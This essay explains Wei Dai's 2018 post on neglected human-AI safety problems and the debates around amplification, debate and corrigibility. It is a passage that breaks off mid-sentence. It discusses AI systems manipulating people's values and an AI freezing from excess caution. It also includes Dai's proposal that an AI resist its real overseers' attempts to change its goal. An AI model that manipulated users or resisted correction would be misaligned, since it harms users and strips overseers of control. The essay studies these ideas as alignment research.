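# Wei Dai's "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety"

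## How alignment plans of 2018 relied on human judgment

Wei Dai is a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and philosophy on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field discuss their work. In December 2018 Dai argued in a two-page post there, "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", that AI systems that do what their users want could still damage human values, either by accident or because some people would use their AI to manipulate others.

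Dai was responding to a group of alignment plans, several of them from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Since nobody could write down what a powerful AI ought to do, these plans had the AI learn it from people, by copying them, asking them or predicting their judgments.

### Terms

Christiano called his target intent alignment. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined an intent-aligned AI as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. An AI that wants to fill the future with paperclips when people want to flourish is not intent-aligned.

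Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and leave humans in control of it. In the standard example, a corrigible AI lets its operators switch it off. Christiano used the word more broadly to describe an AI that also helps people notice its mistakes and make better decisions. He hoped corrigibility would reinforce itself, because an AI with a roughly correct understanding of someone's preferences should see that the person would want that understanding improved, and should help improve it.

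Two more terms come from machine learning and describe ways a trained system fails. An adversarial example is an input chosen, by design or by search, to make a system misjudge it. AIhub's *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021) gives the classic case, in which a very slight change to an image makes a neural network misidentify it with high confidence. Distributional shift is a change from the kind of situation a system was trained on to a kind it has not encountered, as when a car that learned to drive on dry roads reaches snow. Dai's post applied both ideas to people.

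### Approval-directed AI

Christiano described approval-directed AI in a December 2014 essay, which the forum reran in November 2018. Most people thinking about AI safety had pictured a machine with a goal and asked how to give it the right one. Christiano instead proposed a machine that picks each action by how highly a particular person would rate it.

His example has a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering that action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh is the overseer, the human whose judgments train or check an AI. The AI may later serve other people.

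The whole design depends on the human judgment in the rating. Arthur takes only actions that look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits how well Arthur can act. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

Rating well also takes skill. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It believes that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always scores the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. To prevent this, Hugh has to give ratings that reflect how bad a collapse would be, or mark down the risk itself.

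Christiano accepted these limits partly because judging actions is much less demanding than judging outcomes, which for a powerful AI requires an overseer who can in principle evaluate the entire future. The overseer and the AI can start out simple and grow more capable together, provided that early overseers approve of handing over to more capable ones and can recognize a real improvement. He also expected errors to be mild. If a bored overseer skimmed the options, the AI would behave listlessly, and someone would notice.

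In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, on Arbital, Christiano proposed making the human overseer, Hugh, more capable by letting him consult the AI, Arthur, while rating Arthur's proposals. With that help, Hugh could oversee a slightly smarter Arthur, then consult that one, and so on.

Christiano acknowledged a weakness in human judgment in the 2014 essay. He wrote that a person who thought about a question for a very long time might end up with different priorities, and might care less about the real world or decide that it was a simulation. He preferred to ask what someone would say after a few hours at a desk under completely normal conditions. He was relying on Hugh's judgment in familiar circumstances and conceding that it might not be reliable elsewhere.

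A reader of the essay raised a worse case, in which a search shows a simulation of Hugh every course of action Arthur could take and eventually finds one whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving it. In machine learning terms, that description is an adversarial example and Hugh is the classifier. The reply in the thread was that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever process generates the options, but that a long enough search, even by a dumb process, would still find actions that Hugh misjudges.

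### Amplification

Making the overseer smarter was the job of amplification, in full iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) explains the scheme with the work of a personal assistant:

1. A human, H, does the job, and an AI called A[0] learns to imitate H at reading instructions, writing emails and scheduling meetings. H's conduct is the standard here. A[0] has no abilities H lacks, but it runs faster and H can use many copies of it.
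2. H takes on the job again with copies of A[0] as staff. One copy finds a time for the client's team meetings, another picks lunch, another balances the budget. H decides what to delegate and what to make of the results. This is the amplification step.
3. A new AI, A[1], learns to produce quickly what H and the copies produced slowly. This is distillation.
4. H goes back to work with copies of A[1], their joint output trains A[2], and the cycle continues.

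In symbols, A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])). The AI changes every round and H stays in the formula throughout.

Cotra compares the method to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go by searching ahead using its own rough estimates, then training to predict the results of the search. The rules of Go determine who won, but no such rules settle a question about public policy, so amplification has to rely on H's choices instead.

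*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the scheme into a training procedure for answering questions. H receives a question, poses a subquestion, gets the AI's answer, and repeats this a fixed number of times before writing a final answer. A second model is trained on these transcripts to predict H's decisions, and then generates most of the training data in H's place. This saves a great deal of human labor, but the mistakes H tends to make can also spread through the data.

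Their example compares two designs for a transit system. H might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how to weigh benefits and which risks are acceptable. The three researchers hoped the AI would learn those values from H while learning to make sophisticated decisions. H therefore supplies the method of reasoning and the values together, and the AI gets no separate statement of either.

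OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) requires that H be able to split a piece of a task into clear smaller components and do very small instances of the task unaided. For example, a person defending a computer network could split the task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and combinations of the two, while a small instance might be deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues added that a person coordinating several copies of the AI must do at least slightly better than a single copy. Cotra's stronger conditions are that both amplification and distillation must preserve alignment, and that at least some people must be able to use AI help to extend their abilities without limit.

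The 2018 experiments left all of this open for humans, because a hand-coded algorithm played H instead of a person. The AI learned five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, almost as quickly as one that trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of labeled examples. These results are decent evidence that the training loop is stable, but Christiano and colleagues said plainly that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break up messy real-world problems.

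The experiment also didn't test whether a person's judgment would remain sound in H's role. The researchers had to keep retraining the model that imitated H, because the answers it received kept changing as the AI improved. A real person would face the same changes, and after many rounds would be weighing answers from a system far more capable than the initial one, on questions no human had handled before. Cotra's conditions assume that H is aligned at the start, and they cover whether the process preserves that alignment but not whether it might change H.

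### Motivation and competence

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, published in April 2018 and rerun by the forum that November, Christiano defined the scope of his project. He wrote that an AI is aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do." An AI that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them is still aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. Christiano compared it to a devoted human assistant, who may misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or lack some knowledge. Knowing more would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned.

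Christiano treated moral and psychological errors like the apples example, and did not count them as alignment problems. In an exchange that spring he had listed some grave ones. An AI might give in to a blackmailer when its operators, on reflection, would have refused, or it might run simulations without realizing that they contained suffering on a catastrophic scale. He argued that people would face such problems with or without AI, and that the techniques for solving them would probably be unrelated to those for building an AI that won't kill everyone. Another participant in the exchange had thought of every item on the list as an alignment failure.

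In a comment on the November rerun, Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, called the two subproblems by their usual names, motivation (getting an AI to try to do what people want) and competence (making it good enough to succeed). Shah thought motivation was the major, urgent difficulty, because a well-meaning AI would make mistakes but seemed much less likely to cause human extinction. He also thought people already had some understanding of the motivation problem, since they can easily picture one human sincerely trying to help another, while it is very hard to picture one who could derive the ideal course of action from another's goals.

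Christiano's post described many of the problems outside his definition of alignment as "much less urgent". Dai wrote that the split between alignment and competence seemed useful for dividing up work, but that it put some crucial problems in the competence half and implied they mattered less. Dai's two examples were helping humans understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs.

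Christiano's narrow definition of alignment also risked confusion, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older research group, had published definitions that covered the whole task of getting good outcomes from advanced AI. Someone used to those definitions could mistake optimism about Christiano's narrow problem for optimism about the whole task.

Christiano conceded that using a definition to set research priorities was bad practice and that he should not have written the line about urgency. He later decided that the wording did reflect what he meant, and he still believed that motivation was the more pressing problem, for reasons he could state separately. The two nearly agreed to use "beneficial AI" for the broad field and "alignment" for the narrow one. Dai thought those terms were the best on their merits, if everyone could be persuaded to switch.

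### The unsafe query

The sharpest argument in the thread began when Shah suggested that a well-motivated AI would easily realize that it should help people understand their values, and that it should take no irreversible, high-impact action until they did.

Dai asked how the AI could tell which actions were irreversible. Whether an action is reversible depends on what one values. Someone who believes that only preventing suffering matters might conclude that all available resources should go to stopping space colonization, and would then see a day spent on anything else as an irreversible loss. An AI that is deeply unsure about human values would have to treat nearly every action as possibly irreversible.

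Shah said he had a looser idea in mind, in which the AI would only have to predict which actions would seem crazy to a human and get approval for those, much as an employee knows what to clear with a manager.

Dai responded by comparing the human manager to "a really badly designed AI" with an architecture nobody understands and tangled code full of security holes. In this comparison, the human does not know its ultimate values and is confused even about its provisional ones. People call it safe only because it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

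When an advanced AI describes a plan of a kind no human has ever considered and asks whether to go ahead, human judgment might give no sensible answer, and merely considering the question might change the person who has to answer. No engineer would let a far more powerful system feed arbitrary inputs to a component with these weaknesses and trust the output. Dai concluded that the AI has to ask smaller questions that the human can safely handle, and never the real question directly. From the replies, it has to infer what the human would say about the actual choice if it were safe to consider. An AI that did this badly could corrupt the human, misjudge what the human would approve, or both.

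Asking a human was supposed to be the safeguard that made an AI's incompetence tolerable. But if asking safely is itself a difficult skill, even an AI with the best motives can do harm when it asks.

Amplification breaks big questions into small ones, but in the procedure Christiano and colleagues published, H reads the original question and decides how to divide it, so H is the first to see any dangerous input. Christiano had also worked on a stricter variant, meta-execution, in which each human sees only a small piece of text at a time. This protects people from much of the dangerous input but also takes away much of what they reason with. Dai had pointed out in an earlier discussion that nobody yet knew whether humans restricted in this way could solve every kind of problem. If they could not, the resulting AI might be very capable in some areas and weak in others, and the weak areas could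 include the judgment needed to keep its questions safe.

Shah agreed that this no longer looked like an easy problem, at least if a human had to give the right answer about any possible action. He thought people could avoid having to do that by gradually expanding what AI does and by deliberating at length before approving anything with a large impact.

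## The December 2018 post and its two problems

Dai developed these objections in two short posts in December 2018. The forum's *Human-AI Safety* topic page lists "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" under December 13 and "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" under December 16.

In the December 16 post, Dai did not mention amplification and wrote only that other safety approaches were not taking the two problems into account and needed to. The companion post of December 13 makes it much clearer which approaches Dai meant. There, Dai warned AI designers against starting from the assumption that humans are safe and trying to prove by induction that increasingly powerful AI systems stay safe as a team of humans trains them and adds them to the team. This describes amplification without naming it, and commenters under both posts discussed amplification by name.

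A proof by induction needs both a true first case and a step from each case to the next. In amplification, the first case is a human, and Dai did not think researchers were justified in assuming that humans are safe.

Dai used "human safety problems" to mean the ways people can fail, or others can make them fail, especially in unfamiliar situations. Dai thought many AI safety problems probably have a human counterpart. Designers could use AI to reduce human safety problems, either by transferring power from humans to AI systems built for safety from the start or by supporting the safeguards people already have, such as moral and philosophical reflection. Dai also saw an obligation to address these problems, because even an aligned AI could make them worse.

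### Corruption by accident

The first problem in the December 16 post is that an aligned AI might unintentionally corrupt its users' values, which means changing them in ways the users would reject if they could reflect on the changes well.

Dai's premise was that human values have the same weaknesses as other products of learning. They formed in a limited range of situations, and Dai suspected that they make sense only in those situations and very similar ones, and produce nearly random answers elsewhere. Commenters soon asked what it could mean for someone's own values to be wrong. Dai described four ways a helpful AI could push people into unfamiliar situations where their values might fail.

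An AI might give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such new situations, that their moral development could not keep up. This is distributional shift with a person in place of the neural network. It could happen even if the AI only gave people what they asked for.

AI might also offer people things they could not resist. Dai's examples were more powerful versions of video game and social media addiction, which appeal strongly to some parts of a person's motivation. Shah later imagined a paradise where everyone takes recreational drugs with no side effects. The people in it would probably never check whether this was what they had wanted.

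Trying to learn what people like most creates another danger. An AI that searches a huge number of possibilities for the one a person rates highest is also, in effect, searching for the one the person overrates most. Dai gave no numbers, but some invented ones show how this works.

Suppose a person correctly judges a familiar option to be worth 10. The unfamiliar options are all worth 0, but the person's judgments of them have normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The AI shows the person the familiar option and the unfamiliar option that looks best to them.

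| Unfamiliar options searched | Average apparent value of the best-looking one | Chance that it beats the familiar option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 21% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | over 99.9% |

The person usually keeps the familiar option after a search of ten, but after a search of a thousand they almost always swap something worth 10 for something worth nothing, and feel sure they have gained. Better judgment helps only up to a point. If the typical error falls by half, the best of 1,000 options looks worth about 8 on average, so the person usually keeps the familiar one. But if the search grows to roughly 20,000 options, the best one looks worth about 10 on average.

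The example is simple, and real errors would not be independent. An AI could also correct for the effect by marking down high ratings of unfamiliar things. To do that well, it would need an accurate estimate of how unreliable the person's judgment is in untested cases, and it could not mark everything down, because some new options really are very good. Dai suspected that the effect already occurs in ordinary life, and suggested that many ineffective charities are in essence adversarial examples for the part of the mind that judges how much good we are doing.

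Dai's last route was moral argument. An AI that is asked for help with a philosophical question, or sincerely volunteers it, might come up with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI that generates many arguments and keeps the most convincing will tend to select both for soundness and for flaws the user cannot see. The resulting error may also be harder to undo than a bad purchase, since a person who has accepted a false moral principle may use it to judge the next argument.

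Dai acknowledged that people would invent new addictions and other disruptive technologies even without AI, but worried that AI would by default speed up these inventions more than it sped up people's understanding of how to handle them safely.

One commenter expected a superintelligent AI to think of all this itself and try hard to avoid it. Dai answered that some users will not worry about value corruption, and that under some alignment schemes their AI will worry no more than they do. Even an AI that did care would still have difficulty asking its user questions safely, a problem Dai had raised with Shah. A very cautious AI might freeze or make a long series of poor decisions that seemed safe.

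### Corruption on purpose

The second problem arises in a world with many AI systems, some unaligned and others aligned to different people. People would have a strong incentive to use their AI to shift other people's values in directions that benefit themselves, even if the harm to others was greater than their own gain.

In the earlier thread, Dai had given Shah the example of Alice, who has an aligned AI and sees a benefit in manipulating Bob. Her AI's alignment does not protect Bob, because Alice wants it to manipulate him. Shah hoped that if aligned AI systems were as capable as their rivals, Bob's own AI would automatically defend him, though he acknowledged that defense might be much harder than offense. In the December 16 post, Dai explained why defense is probably much harder.

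The attacker can easily measure success. Suppose Alice wants Bob to give money to her cause. Her AI can try one message after another and check whether Bob donates, or whether he begins to express the values it is trying to instill. This is an optimization problem with clear feedback, so an AI should learn to solve it relatively easily.

Bob's AI has no such signal. It may be able to predict that a message will change Bob's mind, but a sound argument or important news would change his mind too. It has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and Dai saw no clear way to teach or program an AI to do that. Bob could cut off all outside contact, even with other people, since any of them might be repeating what an AI told them to say, but Dai thought this would badly damage Bob's moral development.

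Some alignment research depended on defense having the advantage, at least under controlled conditions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Their central claim was that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the same is true of moral arguments outside the game, Bob's AI could protect him by answering Alice's AI, without Bob having to shut anyone out. But Irving and colleagues said that the claim needs testing in each setting. In their game, the two sides also take turns before a judge who is trying to work out which of them is right. Alice's AI could instead flatter Bob or influence him through a friend, without making an argument.

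Dai also saw an advantage for people with simple values. Someone who wants only to maximize the complexity of the universe, the level of technology, or the glory of their god sees no need for further moral development. They can tell an AI to block any message that might change their values, and they lose nothing by their own standards. People with complex values who are unsure about morality cannot do the same, because they may need those messages to work out what is right. Dai admitted that it might be acceptable to try to manipulate people whose values were very likely to be wrong, especially if they were attempting the same thing, but he expected those people to defend themselves much more easily.

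Unaligned AI systems with simple goals would share this advantage, as would people who wrongly think their values are simple. Those people could end up using it to protect their mistake.

Shah asked why Dai singled out value corruption, when competing AI systems could do many kinds of damage even if each was aligned to someone. Dai replied that AI systems might become very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging securely and verifiably, and that this could solve the general problem of damage from competition. However, the terms of a merger would probably reflect the balance of power before it, and competition over values would by default have shifted that balance toward simpler values. Shah relayed the reply in his *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018), where he called it plausible but was not confident either way.

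### An AI that answers to idealized humans

In the companion post, Dai suggested giving the final say to idealized humans, hypothetical people who reason in safe conditions, free from manipulation and from situations they are not ready for. Dai's example was a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, in a familiar and supportive virtual environment with other people for company. An AI could take as its final goal whatever a group of these people would conclude once further reflection no longer changed their views.

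No early AI would have the computing power to work out those conclusions. Dai therefore proposed a hybrid, which he credited to a hint from the forum participant Vladimir Nesov. The designers would give the AI the final goal that refers to idealized humans, along with the advice that it can serve this goal for now by learning from real ones, perhaps by imitating them or inferring their values from what they do. Once the AI is powerful enough, it would stop relying on real humans and work out directly what the idealized humans would want. If the real humans have become corrupted by then, the AI might recover the values they lost.

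Dai added in the comments that the AI should not wait for real people to start contradicting one another before making the switch, because they might all have become corrupted in the same direction. Dai also said that it should start protecting itself from them even earlier and resist any of their attempts to change its final goal.

This conflicts with corrigibility, which is supposed to let people fix their mistakes. If the designers defined "idealized human" badly, the AI would resist their efforts to correct the definition. Dai accepted this, writing under the December 16 post that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety. One reply was that an AI could be corrigible to idealized humans instead of real ones, and Dai asked whether amplification could produce such an AI.

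Shah objected that he would often trust real people in a situation over idealized people who reason about it from far away. He cited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it. Shah also used Dai's own concept against him, arguing that real life would be a distributional shift for someone who had only ever lived in a safe virtual environment.

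Christiano answered that idealized humans could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views. Dai agreed, and said that, unlike in real life, nobody would force strange experiences on them before they were ready. Shah had thought the idealization was meant to avoid risky experiences altogether, and he withdrew the objection. He still raised a related difficulty, that an idealized Hitchens might decline to be waterboarded for his own comfort, even though the experience mattered for deciding what to do for everyone else.

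Another commenter doubted that idealized humans would be inherently better than real ones. An AI would have to predict what they would think, and its predictions might be inaccurate, or the simulated people might stay sane for only an hour at a time. These people would also have all the usual human vulnerabilities if anything took them out of their safe environment. The commenter thought their main advantage was that an AI could consult them when no real person was available.

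Dai had called reflection, which the hybrid proposal depends on, one of humanity's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter disagreed and regarded low-level instincts as the safety check. In the commenter's view, a grand theory of society might lead someone to conclude that they should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but the gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong stops them.

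Dai replied that gut instincts come from a very narrow set of experiences, and gave an example outside it. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Dai asked whether the player may shut the game down, and whether the answer changes if identical creatures exist in many other copies of the game. He also asked whether it helps to save the creatures first, even if the player never intends to resume the game. Refusing to shut anything down is also risky, because if shutting the game down is fine, keeping it running could waste a great deal of resources that might do more good elsewhere.

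Another participant answered these questions using a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the great wrong is the irreversible destruction of unique knowledge and experience. Under this principle, saving the game first would be enough if there were some chance of resuming it, and identical copies would be expendable. Dai responded with a thought experiment in which a creature can press a button to blow up another creature on an isolated computer and get a small reward. The first creature has no access to the other's knowledge, so by Aaronson's reasoning it loses nothing by pressing the button. Dai thought this could not be right, and that the answers should depend partly on whether the creatures are conscious and whether they are suffering.

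The exchange supports both sides to some extent. Instinct gives little guidance about the game, but the first explicit principle anyone tried also failed, on a case its defender had not considered. Dai agreed that reflection goes wrong fairly often and saw no alternative to learning to reflect better, possibly with help from AI. Dai later decided it was best to treat instinct and reflection as checks on each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. This fails if both are wrong in the same direction, or if a person is confident enough in one to override the other.

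### The wrong kinds of progress

The third idea in the companion post was that some approaches to alignment would speed up the wrong kinds of intellectual progress. Dai expressed it using the polynomial hierarchy, a way of ranking problems in the theory of computation. Irving and colleagues had applied the same ranking to alignment methods a few months earlier, with a fast algorithm, H, standing in for the human judge:

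- At the bottom is the class P, where H can compute the answer itself. This corresponds to an AI that imitates what a human can already do.
- For problems in NP, H may not be able to find an answer but can check one, written ∃x H(q, x): there is an answer x to question q that H accepts. A person who cannot do a backflip can still judge whether a robot has done one.
- At the next level, H needs help even to check. The condition is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that some answer x survives every possible objection y.
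- Higher levels add replies to the objections, objections to the replies, and so on.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which one AI recommends a vacation in Bali and another points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The first replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveler might not have thought of either point but can judge both after hearing them.

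Dai worried that several alignment approaches would mainly help with problems low in this ranking. Much of technology seems to belong there, since a person can test whether a new battery lasts longer without understanding its chemistry. Philosophical progress might sit much higher or outside the ranking entirely, or people might not know how to pose it as such a problem. AI would then give people new powers faster than it helped them understand how to use those powers.

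Irving and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds and perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains every level of the polynomial hierarchy. They described this as only an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to get that far. The proof also relies on a judge who answers the final, small question correctly. A moral dispute may have no final question that a human can reliably judge.

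Forethought's later essay *Can AI do philosophy?* gives a reason to expect the opposite pattern. Philosophy needs almost no experiments. Nobody has to build anything to work on Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about rational choice. Progress in empirical fields, however, will at some point have to wait for things to be built and experiments to be run. Much of philosophy could therefore advance faster than the empirical sciences once there are very large numbers of capable AI systems. This is a good point about speed, but it does not answer Dai's worry about checking, because scientists also rely on experiments to find out that they are wrong. Forethought acknowledges that the argument is not enough to show that AI will be good at philosophy.

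Dai was comparing a world with aligned AI to one with no AI, and accepted that aligned AI would still be better than only unaligned AI. When a reader asked how an aligned AI could do this kind of harm, Dai described a world that has not yet invented nuclear weapons. Someone builds an aligned AI that is extremely good at designing them and only slightly better than humans at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nuclear weapons never exist, but if more than one nation has the AI, the weapons will arrive sooner. Dai had argued to Shah that a technology that made people smarter would, by contrast, probably speed up moral and technical progress about equally, and Shah agreed.

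The reader suspected that choosing a better alignment method would not help for long, because a corrigible AI would soon acquire the missing abilities to serve its user. Dai conceded the point. One possible remedy was an AI that is especially good at coordinating with other AIs, so that they could agree not to develop the weapons, but Dai was unsure whether corrigibility would let users override such agreements. Dai wrote that if every other remedy failed, the only way to avoid the problem might be to stop developing AI.

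## Replies from alignment researchers, 2018 and 2019

Most of the researchers who replied accepted that Dai's two problems were real. Shah wrote in his newsletter in December 2018 that the AI safety community had neglected them, and that he disagreed with Dai mainly about how to solve them. Christiano agreed that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values. The researchers disputed how serious the problems were and whether AI designers were the right people to work on them.

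### Do people fail the way neural networks do?

Under the December 16 post, Dai asked why nobody seemed to have publicized the parallel between human values and machine learning systems before. Researchers had mostly not responded to Dai's earlier attempts to raise it. Shah gave the mundane explanation that readers who agree with a post usually say nothing. A commenter had often seen the underlying worries come up, including in discussions of amplification, but thought the machine learning framing was productive because researchers could go through the known failures of AI systems and check each one for a human version.

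Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their own knowledge. That should help them notice when they are facing an adversarial example. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgments to be horribly wrong outside current environments, but it wasn't obvious to him that careful reasoning would fail too. The distinction mattered for the alignment plans of the time because amplification and debate both build on explicit reasoning rather than intuition, as Shah pointed out in an interview he summarized in *Alignment Newsletter 38*.

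Dai replied that explicit reasoning is often wrong in the short and medium run. Given enough time and friendly people to talk to, it might eventually reach correct judgments, but perhaps only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it. Dai thought that intuition and reasoning, by checking each other, might stop much of the manipulation that other humans attempt, but not all of it, and suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where manipulation worked. An AI could search much harder for something that gets past both checks. Even a person who notices that intuition and reasoning disagree still has to decide what to do, and Dai did not know what the safe choice would be.

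Shah agreed on balance but maintained that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in, while neural networks misjudge images that barely differ from their training data. This is a good reason to doubt that human judgment breaks down whenever circumstances change. It is less reassuring when an AI searches through options, because even someone with fairly good judgment will overrate a worthless one if the AI looks through enough of them.

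Later evidence suggests that people share at least some of the weaknesses of image classifiers. In an experiment described in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk published by FAR.AI, subtle image changes that fool a group of computer vision systems also biased what people saw, and larger changes had a stronger effect. But the experiment tested perception, so it provides little evidence about how well someone's values withstand a persuasive argument.

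Christiano asked what the analogy added to the fact that people behave badly on some inputs. He thought the problem and the available solutions were quite different from those for security flaws in machine learning. Dai answered that the analogy had made the failures seem more common. Dai had previously thought of them as something like software bugs, which appear in rare edge cases, but now suspected that humans "only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region" of possible inputs, with bad behavior all around it.

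Designers can hope to list and avoid failures of human judgment if those failures are rare. But if sensible judgment is rare, an AI has to keep people within the range of situations where they judge sensibly, which nobody can describe, while also changing the world on their behalf. The analogy is a reason to take this second possibility seriously, but it can't show how large that range is, and neither Dai nor Christiano had a measurement of it.

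Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, replied in April 2019 that Kosoy's own work on reinforcement learning already covered such failures. In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error from a reward signal, which is dangerous in a world with traps, where a single mistake can be permanent. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) describes Kosoy's remedy of letting the AI occasionally delegate an action to an external advisor.

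Kosoy's earlier post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* also covers "corrupt" states, where neither the advisor nor the reward can be trusted any longer. Kosoy counted human failures of judgment in incomprehensible situations as a special case of these. The advisor only has to avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of choosing a nearly optimal one.

Kosoy used these assumptions to prove a limit on regret, the reward an AI loses compared with the best possible policy. Kosoy had shown in an earlier version, which required a better advisor, that regret over n steps grows no faster than n^(2/3). The limit on average regret per step therefore shrinks as n^(−1/3), so running the AI a thousand times longer cuts that limit to a tenth.

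Kosoy's method keeps the AI out of corrupt states, and it assumes that an advisor who is still reliable never takes an action that leads into one. Dai's accidental corruption breaks this assumption, because even people with perfectly good values could ask for things that corrupt them. Kosoy acknowledges that the method's requirements are unrealistic for humans, since they include an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. Kosoy had found a way to state the problem mathematically, but the proof assumes a kind of human that Dai doubted exists.

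### Can someone's values be wrong?

When an image classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon, it gets a fact about the picture wrong. A commenter asked what the corresponding fact could be for values, since for the purpose of alignment, a person's values seem to be the standard for judging everything else right or wrong. If there were an objective morality beyond those values, designers should presumably align AI with that instead.

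Dai had no formal answer, but intuitively it seemed wrong to take the nearly random verdicts people would give in very strange situations, call them "real values" and have an AI maximize them.

The commenter objected that all basic values are arbitrary in a sense, because if someone values X only for the sake of Y, then Y is the basic value and nothing further justifies it. The commenter would also expect to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Someone might persuade the commenter to prefer one, but that would probably change the commenter's beliefs about the situations, not the commenter's values.

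Dai replied to the first point that values about familiar situations learned in childhood, or values with deep philosophical justifications, still seem less arbitrary than a value someone holds because a cosmic ray once hit their brain. Values extrapolated at random seem more like the one caused by the cosmic ray. People could use philosophical reasoning to look for a right way to extend the values that make more sense, or to find out whether an objective morality exists.

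The second point led Dai to think instead that values apply to people's mental models of the world, not directly to the world. In a sufficiently alien situation, a person can't build a model and so can't evaluate anything. This makes the indifference understandable, but it also means that a misleading model can make a bad option look good even to someone whose values are sound.

Another commenter posed a dilemma. If our values misfire in some situations and we can never tell, the problem is hopeless, because solving it would require being able to tell. If we can tell, as people can with social media addiction, then our complete values never really misfire, and an AI that models us accurately won't have the problem either.

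The dilemma depends on treating "can tell" as all or nothing. Suppose an AI gives someone a clever argument for a false moral principle. The person would find the flaw after a year of discussion with good critics, but accepts the argument today and tells the AI to act on it tomorrow. The case isn't hopeless, because the error is detectable, but it still does harm because nobody detects it in time. Addiction is similar, since many addicts know they are addicted. An accurate model of a person could predict either what they will say tomorrow or what they would say after the year of discussion. Only the second prediction would protect them, and the AI has to be built to use it.

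The objection does leave Dai with a difficulty, because not every change of values is corruption. Shah said in the interview that he wanted his stated preferences to change as he learned more. Calling a change corrupt means relying on what the person would conclude after reflecting well. If two equally careful ways of reflecting led to opposite conclusions, Dai's definition would not settle which was the corruption.

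### Would an aligned AI protect its user anyway?

A commenter expected a superintelligent AI to avoid value corruption by itself. Dai answered that it might not care, might be paralyzed by caution, or might corrupt its user by being too bold. The commenter objected that if some users and their AI systems don't care about corruption, those systems are simply misaligned with Dai's values, and that things Dai disliked were bound to happen unless Dai's own AI ruled the world. Dai replied that not caring about value corruption is probably an error, and that an aligned AI that helped people prevent or correct it would be doing them a favor as well.

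The commenter thought paralysis came from a lack of knowledge, not from a problem with values. They argued that an AI can weigh the benefit of gathering more information against the harm of waiting, and that losing to competitors while doing nothing is bad by most people's values. This is sensible advice for an AI that knows its user's values but lacks some facts. In Dai's case, the AI doesn't know how the user's values apply to the new situation, and asking the user may change those values. The AI would have to judge the harm of waiting by values it is unsure about.

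Shah had been more hopeful in the November thread. He suggested that an AI could learn from history that power corrupts, that people have disliked the results, and that many people dislike having their motivations exploited. It would then at least be unsure about actions that might have these effects. Dai thought this amounted to training a classifier to recognize harmful changes in values and then using it on technologies unlike anything in its training data. Shah conceded that he didn't know how to handle unprecedented dangers.

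Dai also asked what would happen if some operators were cautious and others weren't. There might be few careless operators, but corrupted people with powerful AI could do enormous harm, and cautious AI systems would be at a disadvantage against less cautious ones. To the extent that this was a problem, Shah wanted to solve it without technical research, either by convincing everyone to be cautious or by gaining enough power to enforce caution. An aligned AI would probably try to protect a worried user, but the objection gives much less reason to expect that everyone else would be protected.

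### The people who train an AI and the people who use it

Shah hoped to deal with human safety problems by training the people who supervise AI not to have them. He imagined that each AI would have its own highly trained supervisors and would learn from them to consider whether people were ready for a technology before handing it over. Dai asked whether the supervisors would also have to stop anyone without the same training from running an AI. That would give them great power, which could corrupt them. Shah answered that they probably would have to, and that this could be a problem, though perhaps not a fatal one.

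Christiano replied to Shah that humans have two roles in amplification. In one, they train the AI to reason corrigibly, because nobody understands corrigible reasoning well enough to program it. Intent alignment requires solving safety problems for these people. Designers can train them to make fewer mistakes and organize their work so that the remaining mistakes do little damage. This role could disappear if MIRI's mathematical research on how agents reason succeeded well enough.

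Highly trained supervisors can't replace the people who later use the AI, because the AI is supposed to help those users get what they really want, and the information about what that is lies in the users themselves, flaws included. Shah said he had been talking only about the trainers.

Christiano suggested several ways to protect users:

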